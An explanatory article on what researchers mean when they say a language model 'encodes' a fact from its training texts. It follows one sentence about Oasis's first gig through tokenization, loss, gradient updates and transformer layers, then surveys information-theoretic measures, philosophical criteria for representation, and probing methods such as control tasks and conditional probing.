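# What it means to say that a language model encodes information from its training texts

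## What happens to a text when a language model is trained on it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train the network by running it on an enormous collection of documents (mostly web pages, along with books, encyclopaedias, academic papers and code) and adjusting it as they go so that its predictions improve. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. The trained network can still name the author of *The Origin of Species*, and researchers describe this by saying that the model "encodes" information from its training texts.

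Loosely, a language model encodes information if the information is present somewhere inside it. People who use the word differ on where to look for the information and what would count as finding it. It helps to follow one sentence through training: "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club." Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to ask why a model might fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. The fact may never have got into the model, or the model may contain it but not produce it in response to that question.

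### Cutting the sentence into tokens

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that most recent models use byte-pair encoding. This method builds the vocabulary from a sample of text before the model's training starts. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), it begins with single characters, replaces the most frequent adjacent pair with a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of rounds or until no pairs remain. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, which lets the tokenizer handle a name that was not in the sample.

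A tokenizer might split the Oasis sentence into eleven tokens: Oasis, played, their, first, gig, at, the, Board, walk, club, and the full stop. This split is an illustration, and another tokenizer might keep "Boardwalk" whole or break "Oasis" in two. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, unlike the number of bytes (51 here).

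### Predicting the next token and measuring the error

During training, the model receives the tokens up to some point in the sentence and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The correct answer is the next token of the document, so this first stage of training needs no human labels. The model then receives the true token, regardless of what it predicted, and predicts the one after that.

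The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For one token, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show, it reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss climbs steeply as the probability approaches 0. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that untrained models set up in the modern way spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, each gets a probability of about 1/100,000, so the loss at every position is about ln 100,000, or 11.5. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a model partway through training that has not yet learned the fact about Oasis.

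| Text so far ends in | Correct next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | played | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| played | their | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| their | first | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| first | gig | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| gig | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| at | the | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| the | Board | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Board | walk | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| walk | club | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| club | . | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average is about 2.5, and more than a quarter of the total comes from "Board". Most of the other tokens can be predicted from a general knowledge of English and of writing about bands. "Board" is harder to predict because many venues could follow "their first gig at the", and only knowing the fact itself makes this one likely. So a sentence carries several kinds of information, and training to reduce the loss pushes the model to learn all of them. Jurafsky and Martin give examples from arithmetic (the square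 root of 4), authorship (*A Room of One's Own*) and prejudice, where a model that repeatedly meets "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

### The gradient step

What training changes is the model's parameters, or weights: the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into probabilities. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

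new weight = old weight − learning rate × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

The calculation starts at the output, where the model has a raw score for each token. The rate of change of the loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. For "Board" that is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, so the step pushes its score up. For a wrong venue with probability 0.1, the rate is 0.1, so the step pushes its score down, about a tenth as strongly. Backpropagation uses these rates to calculate how the loss changes with each weight that contributed to the scores.

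Suppose that a billion weights each have a rate of change of 0.001, and that the learning rate is 0.0001. Each weight then moves by one ten-millionth. All of them move in a helpful direction, though, and to a first approximation the loss falls by the learning rate times the sum of the squared rates of change, which comes to 0.1. The probability of "Board" rises from 0.001 to about 0.0011. (The figures are round ones, and practical training methods rescale the steps.)

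The effect of one reading is even smaller than this suggests. Developers average the loss over a batch, often of millions of tokens, and update the weights once for the whole batch, so the effect of the Oasis sentence is combined with the effects of recipes, court judgments and computer code. Later batches change the same weights again. No weight is reserved for the sentence, and no step in training saves a copy of it, although models can reproduce some of their training text word for word.

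A model must therefore retain a fact after learning it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) builds on earlier findings that models acquire knowledge during this stage and then partly forget it. In one experiment, the researchers used another model to write 10,000 paraphrases of each text about some invented facts. Every 1,000 gradient steps, a control program set how much of this material to insert. The aim was to raise the probability of the invented knowledge linearly from 0 to 0.08 by the end of training, and the final model did acquire the knowledge. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model gains and loses during training, counting a fact as learned once the model answers at least one question that links its subject to the answer. How often a fact occurred did not by itself explain these gains and losses. The model also acquired the most facts in the last part of training, when the learning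 rate was lowest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger steps simply stored more facts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token first picks out a row from a table of weights, and this row, a list of numbers called the token's embedding, becomes the starting value of a running vector at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the "residual stream". It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer takes in the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions, which in words are:

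vector after attention = old vector + attention output

vector after the layer = vector after attention + feed-forward output

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers. After the last layer, the vector at each position is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues observe that what one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

**Attention** moves information between positions. Suppose the model has processed "Oasis played their first gig at the" and must predict what follows. An attention head, one of many that work in parallel, computes a "query" from the running vector at "the", and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position so far. It compares the query with every key and turns the matches into proportions that sum to 1, such as 0.6 for "Oasis", 0.3 for "gig" and 0.1 spread over the rest. The head then mixes the values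 in those proportions, multiplies the result by another set of weights, and adds it to the vector at "the". That vector now contains some information about Oasis and about a gig.

**Feed-forward layers** work on each position separately. A first matrix of weights expands the running vector to a longer list, typically four times as long. A simple nonlinear function, which in the original design sets negative entries to zero, is then applied, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to the size of the running vector. For a running vector of length d, the two matrices hold 8d² weights in all, compared with about 4d² for standard attention, so roughly two thirds of a layer's weights are in the feed-forward part. With d = 4,096, that is about 134 million feed-forward weights and 67 million attention weights. The feed-forward share is even larger in many newer models. Some share keys and values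 between heads, which shrinks attention, and "mixture-of-experts" models have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer but use only a few of them for any one token. Barez and colleagues connect feed-forward layers with the retrieval of facts, which is one reason researchers have concentrated their search for stored knowledge there.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the running vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with only four candidates, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

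Some information needs very little of this machinery. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only the embedding table and the final matrix. It cannot move information between positions, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It could learn that "Walk" follows "Board" in the same way, but predicting "Board" after "the" requires a model that can use "Oasis" and "gig" from several tokens earlier.

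### Weights and activations

The running vectors, the queries and keys, and the long lists inside the feed-forward layers are activations, which are numbers that the model computes as it processes an input and that change with the input. Serving software may keep some of them during a conversation to avoid recomputing them, but they are not part of the model that developers store and distribute. The weights are part of that model, and they stay the same while it answers, regardless of who is using it.

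"The model encodes X" can refer to either the weights or the activations. When Calderon and colleagues write that models encode a vast amount of factual information, they mean in the weights. Jacob Andreas of MIT often means the activations. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Andreas described texts in which someone pours coloured liquids from beaker to beaker. A simple classifier could recover a beaker's current state from the activations of fairly small models about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing ever changes. What a beaker holds halfway through such a text is a fact about that text, and the activations encoding it are discarded when the computation ends. Activations can also encode background knowledge. When a model processes the name "Oasis", its weights may add the information that this is a band to the running vector. That information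 is then present permanently in the weights and temporarily in the vector.

Changing a model's activations has a more temporary effect than changing its weights. Andreas and his students altered the activations at the name "Sundar Pichai" so that the model wrote about him as an executive at Apple. The change lasted only for that computation and did not affect the model's representation of Google. A change to the weights would have carried over into every later conversation.

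### Later training on dialogue and rewards

After this first stage, called pretraining, a model continues documents. Given a quiz question about the Boardwalk club, it may well produce another quiz question instead of an answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same loss, but on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses, usually with the better one marked by people, and apply reinforcement learning or a related method to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. Developers also reward many recent models for correct final answers, which trains the models to write intermediate text, or "thinking", before they answer.

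The later stages of training adjust weights that pretraining has already set. They can add new information, but much of their effect is on which information the model produces and in what form. Calderon and colleagues therefore look to pretraining when a fact is missing, and to later training when a fact is present but hard to retrieve. The later stages also complicate measurement. A model trained to answer questions may continue an unfinished sentence without stating the fact, so the team tested each fact both with an unfinished passage and with a question placed after the same passage.

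### Text that the model has in front of it

A model can also use information that is in its prompt but not in its weights. If a user pastes in the Oasis sentence and asks who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, attention can carry "Oasis" from the pasted text to the answer. The model can likewise use web search results that a chat system places in the prompt, or saved notes about a user that the system inserts into later conversations. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting does not update the weights; only the context and the activations change. A correct answer from a product with search switched on is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues count as factual knowledge only what a model can answer without external tools.

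Information a model learned in training can conflict with information in its prompt. Andreas recalled giving an older model, which he thought was GPT-J, the sentence "Sundar Pichai works for Apple". The model went on to call Pichai the CEO of Google, because the association in its weights overrode the text in the prompt. He said that by the time he spoke, larger models could handle a similar case that the small model had failed, a story about a 27-year-old firefighter named Barack Obama.

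### Other things called encoding

"Encoding" also has several related uses that have little to do with what a model learns from its training texts. A character encoding such as UTF-8 assigns bytes to characters, so the "O" of "Oasis" is byte 79 in every UTF-8 file, and storing it involves no learning. Programmers also speak of encoding a text when a tokenizer turns it into tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* uses "encoder" for the function that does this, which applies a fixed series of merges and gives the same result every time. Positional encoding marks a token's position in the sequence. A diagram in lecture slides from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore, shows it being added to the embedding at the start, though many recent models build position into attention instead.

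BERT, the best-known family of encoder models, takes in a text and outputs a vector for each token, and Jurafsky and Martin call that output an encoding. GPT, Claude and Llama are decoders, which generate text. The labels "encoder" and "decoder" describe what a network outputs, and a decoder can encode facts about Oasis in its weights just as BERT can.

The closest related use of "encoding" comes from psychology, where it means the first stage of human memory, before storage and retrieval. Calderon and colleagues draw an explicit analogy to human memory, using "encoding" for representation in the weights and "recall" for access to it. The analogy is loose in one respect, because psychologists use "encoding" for an event, whereas a researcher who says that a model encodes the Boardwalk gig is describing a state, namely whatever remains in the weights after training on the sentence and everything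 that followed it.

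## What does it mean to say that a model encodes something?

Suppose a researcher says that a trained model encodes where Oasis played their first gig. She could mean at least five things:

- The numbers inside the model depend statistically on the fact. If the training texts had named another club, the numbers would tend to be different.
- A simple program could work out the venue from the model's activations.
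- The model uses information about the venue when it writes about Oasis.
- Something in the model stands for the venue, and could be wrong about it.
- The model writes "Boardwalk" when it continues a passage like those it met in training.

A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Statistical dependence is so easy to find that we learn little about a model by finding it. The capacity to be wrong is so demanding a criterion that philosophers disagree about whether language models meet it. Calderon and colleagues test for reproduction, which concerns behaviour. If the passage does not contain the venue and the model supplies it more often than guessing would explain, the weights must hold the fact. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the fact but need a different passage to produce it.

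### Statistical dependence

The standard measure of statistical dependence is mutual information. It starts from entropy, H(Y), the average surprise at learning the value of something uncertain. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between R and Y is the amount by which knowing R lowers the entropy of Y:

I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of smoke and fire. Someone who sees smoke is less uncertain about whether there is a fire, so smoke carries information about fire.

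A single fixed fact has no entropy, so to apply the measure to the fact about Oasis, we have to imagine a range of cases. One range is the models that training would have produced from slightly different texts. If we replaced "Boardwalk" with another club's name wherever the fact appears and repeated the training exactly, at least some weights would almost certainly differ. By this standard, the weights encode nearly every sentence in the training texts, including sentences that nobody could ever recover from them.

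Activations raise a similar problem. In probing, researchers train a small classifier (a probe) to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that the goal of probing should be to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property. They then showed that, by this measure, BERT's vectors carry as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. They cannot carry more, because BERT computes them from the sentence alone, and processing a text can never add information about a property (the data-processing inequality). They also carry no less, because the space of possible vectors is so much larger than the set of sentences that two sentences will practically never get the same vectors (the argument ignores rounding).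 Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work back from the vectors to the sentence.

This argument would hold even if BERT had learned nothing. It applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as the network gives different sentences different vectors. It also applies to scrambled text. If we reorder the letters of every text by one fixed, reversible rule, the result looks like gibberish but has exactly as much mutual information with the parts of speech as the original. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

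Mutual information is an even worse measure for facts. If no two bands in a sample share a name, each name determines where that band first played. The mutual information between names and venues is then at its maximum before a model processes the names, and it stays there whether or not the model has learned any of the venues.

### Information that is hard to reach

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the information. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates this with two prime numbers: 2^k − 1, for some k that makes it prime, and the next prime after it. Each description picks out exactly one number. There is a fast way to write out the digits of 2^k − 1, but no known way to find the next prime that is much faster than testing one number after another. Hewitt's intuition is that he knows the first number but not the second.

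He then imagines three boxes that take in 3SAT problems. Each problem is a logical formula with n variables, and solving it means finding true or false values for them that make the formula true. There are 2^n combinations of values, and no known method is fast in every case. The "gold" box prints a solution in ones and zeros whenever one exists. The "unk" box also prints a solution, but in the words "blep" and "fren", and a coin toss when it was built decided which word stands for 1. The "id" box prints a different serial number for each problem.

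All three outputs determine whether the formula has a solution, so they have the same mutual information with the answer. Someone given the serial number still has to do all the work of finding that answer, while someone given the bleps and frens has hardly any left, since they can try both readings on a few formulas and see which one works. Hewitt summarizes the idea as "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He thinks that neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they have done useful work on the input and stored the result in an unfamiliar code.

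### Usable information

To measure this ease, Hewitt uses a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, called V-information or usable information:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

V is the set of allowed readers, where a reader is a function that takes the representation R and outputs a probability for each possible value of Y. H_V(Y|R) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve. The loss is the one used to train the model, but measured in bits (−log₂ instead of −ln). H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss when readers get a fixed placeholder instead of R. V must include readers that ignore their input, so that access to R never increases the lowest average loss. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

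Suppose Y is whether a band played its first gig in Manchester, and half the bands in a sample did. Suppose also that an early layer of a model holds two numbers for each band, a and b. Each is 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. A band first played in Manchester if and only if a and b differ.

With no information, a reader does best by predicting 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit. An unrestricted reader can check whether a and b differ, which reduces the loss to 0. Now let V contain only linear readers, which multiply each number by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the total into a probability. Increasing the weight on a improves predictions for bands with a = 1 and b = 0, but worsens them just as much for bands with a = 1 and b = 1. The best linear reader therefore still predicts 0.5 for every band. Suppose a later layer computes a new number c, which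 is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise. A linear reader can then predict the answer from c with a loss as close to 0 as we like.

| Allowed readers | What they read | H_V(Y) | H_V(Y given R) | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | a and b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear | a and b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear | c | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Real cases fall in between. If the best linear reader gave the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for every band, its loss would be 0.32 bits and the usable information would be 0.68 bits.

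Usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase as a model processes its input. For example, a linear probe may fail to predict where the band Oasis comes from when given the embedding of "Oasis", but succeed when given the representation ten layers later. The model's weights produced this increase, so it is evidence that they contain information about Oasis.

The drawback is that the answer depends on V. Hewitt considers the complaint that, on his account, a network seems to encode more whenever somebody invents a better way of reading it, although the network has not changed. He says one can either accept that what a network encodes is relative to the reader, or say that the better method was always possible and that any measurement gives only a lower bound. The second option seems more natural for someone who wants to describe the model. It also implies that failing to read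 a property from the model is weak evidence that the property is absent.

The model may also not use the information that a reader can extract from it. Hewitt does not mind this, because developers adapt and reuse networks, and information that does not affect one system's output may matter in the next. But anyone who wants to explain why a model gave a particular answer needs to know what information the model used.

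### Harding's three criteria

Harding's aim in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) is explanation. She points out that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation", but that many of their explanations need a stronger sense of the word, one familiar from the philosophy of cognitive science. Suppose that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check this suggestion, the researcher needs some account of what it means for BERT to take a word for a verb.

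Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She calls these criteria information, use and misrepresentation, and gives a test for each.

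For information, the test is whether a probe can predict the property on inputs that were not in the probe's own training data.

To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter alters the activation vector so that probes become less certain about the property, while their readings of other properties stay roughly the same. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. Since nobody knows exactly how the downstream layers read the vector, the change should affect every probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. She suggests concentrating on linear probes that are no larger than necessary. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example from one of her referees, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes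 this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its output may be worse for the task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter takes a case where the model made a mistake and shifts the vector towards the true value of the property, again leaving other properties alone. Harding calls this a "correct" intervention. If moving the vector for "waltzes" from verb towards noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the explanation that BERT had misrepresented the word.

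The same tests would work for a band's home city. If we remove the city from the activations at "Oasis", the model should still name clubs, but its guesses should spread over several cities. If a model treated Oasis as a London band and named a London club, shifting the activations towards Manchester should raise the probability of "Board", the start of "Boardwalk", a Manchester club.

Harding presents these as ideal experiments that real ones approximate. Researchers cannot train every plausible probe or check every other property, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees. She offers the criteria as parts that theories of representation can combine in different ways, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

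### Objections about tasks and maps

Harding's definition is relative to a task. Yetman objects that a representation should explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. Yetman accepts that task-relativity suits Harding's purpose of designing tests, since every experiment has to use a particular task. An experimenter can also largely meet the objection by repeating the test with different tasks. One task would not support a general claim that a model represents a band's home city, but the claim looks reasonable if altering the city changes the model's answers about venues, local accents and nearby record shops.

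Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A driver with an accurate map will reliably get lost if he lines up the compass on it the wrong way round. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map whose errors are all on other streets. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Harding has a reply to the first case, because she defines an incorrect representation by what happens when the rest of the system handles it in the usual way, and her intervention changes the vector but leaves the later layers unchanged. The second case is harder for her, because her test cannot detect an error that never affects the task.

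Yetman's own account keeps the conditions of information and use, and adds that the behaviour must be robust, meaning that it survives small changes in circumstances. The rival explanation is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and matching outputs, which gives the right answer only for inputs on the list. Yetman's main evidence against it comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a list of memorised games could not have done.

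### What would make a model wrong?

Suppose that an activation is high for bands from Manchester and occasionally for a band from Liverpool. It might stand for "from Manchester" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might stand for "from north-west England" and always be right. The correlations are the same either way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. They argue that a probe and an intervention can show that a model carries and uses information, but cannot by themselves show that anything in it is correct or incorrect. Judging correctness requires a standard, and most theories of the kind they discuss base that standard on a state's function, meaning what the state is supposed to do. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood because that is why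 evolution preserved hearts, and training is the corresponding history for a language model.

It is less clear what function training gives a model's internal states. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a dialogue posted on an online forum, illustrates this difficulty for models that predict text.

One speaker in the dialogue observes that a model which writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next tokens correctly, and so has made no mistake by the standard of its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that developers train chat models further for factual accuracy. This later training preserves internal states because they carry information that helps the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is. The paper suggests more tentatively that predicting text could be enough in closed domains such as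 board games.

Experiments on Othello-GPT give this suggestion some support. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers changed the model's activations to flip a square on the board, and the model then made a move that was legal on the altered board. They add that later work found many local and sometimes conflicting rules inside the model, but no single consistent method of tracking the board. Othello also differs from writing about bands because it has fixed rules that every training example obeys.

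*What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant, 2025) argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, constructed by the models' makers, and do not directly represent the world. The choice between these views may make no practical difference for the Boardwalk gig, since the appropriate thing to write is also true. It matters for a popular error, which could be typical to write but false.

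Some critics reject the appeal to function itself. A commenter on the forum dialogue would explain the mistake by predictions instead. Someone who takes a cow at night for a horse is wrong because they expect to see a horse when they switch on a torch. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's article, holds that no causal history can give a machine's states meaning, because people supply all the meaning when they write the texts, set the training goals and interpret the output. A successful ablation shows that a model uses some information, but it does not decide between these positions. Claiming that the model can also be wrong by its own standard requires a theory of where such standards come from.

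### What encoding does not imply

Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn against applying assumptions about words, maps and diagrams to representations inside brains and AI systems. Several common misunderstandings of "encodes" come from picturing a model as a filing cabinet or a person.

A model can encode the fact about the Boardwalk without storing a copy of any sentence that states it. It might have learned the fact from twenty differently worded articles and be unable to reproduce any of them. Similarly, a trend line carries information about the points it was fitted to, but nobody could recover those points from the line. Models do store some passages word for word, so a model that encodes a fact may also contain a copy of a text that states it. The legal definition of a copy is a separate question.

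The fact also doesn't need its own location in the model. In the worked example, neither a nor b alone gives any clue to whether a band first played in Manchester, but the two together do. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues more generally against looking for a single place or format. He suggests that a transformer holds some content in directions and some in the distances between vectors, which attention makes available to the rest of the computation.

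Belief requires more than information that affects behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four conditions for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject areas, and use. An internal state might help a model name the Boardwalk but fail the coherence condition by marking both "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "Oasis did not first play at the Boardwalk" as true. Millière and Buckner report a related failure in which probes trained to detect truth did worse than chance on negated versions of their training statements.

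A model can also encode a claim without endorsing it. Training pushes a model to predict whatever its texts contain, and predicting the text of a flat-Earth pamphlet requires information about what flat-Earthers claim. A model that encodes this information can still tell a user that the Earth is round.

A model may also encode something false. If every training text had named the wrong club, the model would have learned the wrong club in the same way. Harding gives an invented example involving a stereotype. Suppose that GPT-3, asked who was unwell after "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", answered the patient, but answered the doctor when "she" was changed to "he". One hypothesis would be that the model represents doctors as male. That representation might reflect a real pattern in its training texts but would still be false of many doctors.

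Hewitt's definition of knowledge does not require understanding. He says of it that "one could equally say that of a book", and a textbook makes chemistry easier to learn without understanding any of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of a model's states are about the world, but they say this does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further objection, based on theories on which meaning depends on a speaker's relation to the world. The objection is that models acquire what they encode by predicting text, without acting in the world, taking part in social life or inquiring into what is true.

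Finally, a model may encode something and still not output it when asked. The unk box has solved the formula, but it outputs bleps and frens even when someone asks for ones and zeros. A language model might complete a passage about Oasis with "Boardwalk" and still be unable to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

### The evidence each sense needs

| Sense of "encodes" | Claim about Oasis | Evidence needed |
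|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | The model's numbers would tend to differ if the texts had named another club | Mutual information above zero. For activations, it is enough that different inputs produce different activations |
| Usable information | A limited reader can get the venue or home city from the activations | A reader from a stated set V predicts the property on new cases, and does so better than the same kind of reader given only the input |
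| Use | Information about the venue or city affects what the model writes | An intervention removes that information, leaves other information roughly intact, and worsens the output in the expected way |
| Representation that can be wrong | Something in the model stands for the venue or city, correctly or incorrectly | Evidence of use, an intervention that repairs mistakes, and an argument from training or design about what the state is supposed to track |
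| Reproduction | The model supplies "Boardwalk" in a familiar setting | The model completes a training-like passage that does not contain the answer, more often than guesswork would explain |

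## How can researchers test whether a model encodes something?

Usable information makes precise the claim that someone could read a property from a model. Researchers estimate it by training probes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain a band's home city. She collects the names of 400 bands, half of them from Manchester, and labels each one using an encyclopaedia. She puts each name into the same sentence ("The band Oasis released a new record"), runs the model on it, and saves the running vector at the last token of the name, say after layer 15. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

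Next she trains a linear probe on 300 of these vectors to predict whether a band comes from Manchester, and tests it on the other 100. Only the score on those 100 unseen bands is informative. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 weights to fit 300 labels, and it can almost always get all 300 right even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

Suppose the probe gets 85 of the 100 unseen bands right. Guessing would get about 50, but a probe might beat that using the name alone (an Icelandic spelling makes Manchester unlikely). So she also trains a probe on the embeddings of the names, before any layer has processed them, and perhaps another on a network with random weights.

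A baseline with untrained layers can score almost as well as the trained model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings, for the parts of speech of words in newspaper text. A linear probe on the first layer was right 97.2% of the time. When they put layers with random weights on top of the same word embeddings, the probe was still right 96.3% of the time.

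### Control tasks

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and looking up its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang devised a "control task" to measure how well a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Gig" might always be an adverb, and "the" always a plural noun. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

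selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the 1,000-unit probe has more than a million. On 1,000 test words with real tags, the larger probe gets 973 right and the linear one 972, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. With random tags, the larger probe gets 928 right and the linear one 712. The larger probe can therefore label nearly all the words by memorising a tag for each, and its 973 correct answers are weak evidence that ELMo's activations contain parts of speech in any convenient form. The linear probe can also memorise many tags,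 but its score on real tags is much further above what memorising would explain.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected the final "s" and the proper name separately and combined them itself. If so, the error reflects the probe more than it reflects ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, mostly did not help.

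Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe there relies more on word identity.

This result also shows a weakness of the method. The same probe did worse on random tags at the second layer than at the first, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A related problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that obtains tags by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object that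 the control task is too unlike language, because "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible program for the task would be a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that succeeds by memorising needs many bits, because its long list of exceptions is included in the count.

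### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information that a layer encodes. Hewitt illustrates this with "record", which can be a noun or a verb. In the sentence "They record a record", a baseline probe that sees only each word's embedding tags both occurrences as nouns, the more common tag, and gets three of the four words right. If a layer marked only the verb and held no information about the other three words, a probe on that layer would get one word in four right. Subtracting the baseline would give 25% − 75% = −50%, even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

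Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the second probe both inputs. With B for the baseline and R for the layer's activations, they measure

performance on B and R together − performance on B alone

In the example this is 100% − 75% = 25%. If performance is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, the result estimates conditional usable information, which is how much a limited reader learns about the property Y from R when it already has B:

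I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

Conditional probing settled a question about ELMo that the control tasks had left open. With ordinary subtraction, the first layer gave 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word embeddings, and the second gave 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's advantage. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that the model mostly loses the information already available from the word itself, while information that depends on context persists into much later layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for names of people and places, or for whether a sentence is positive or negative.

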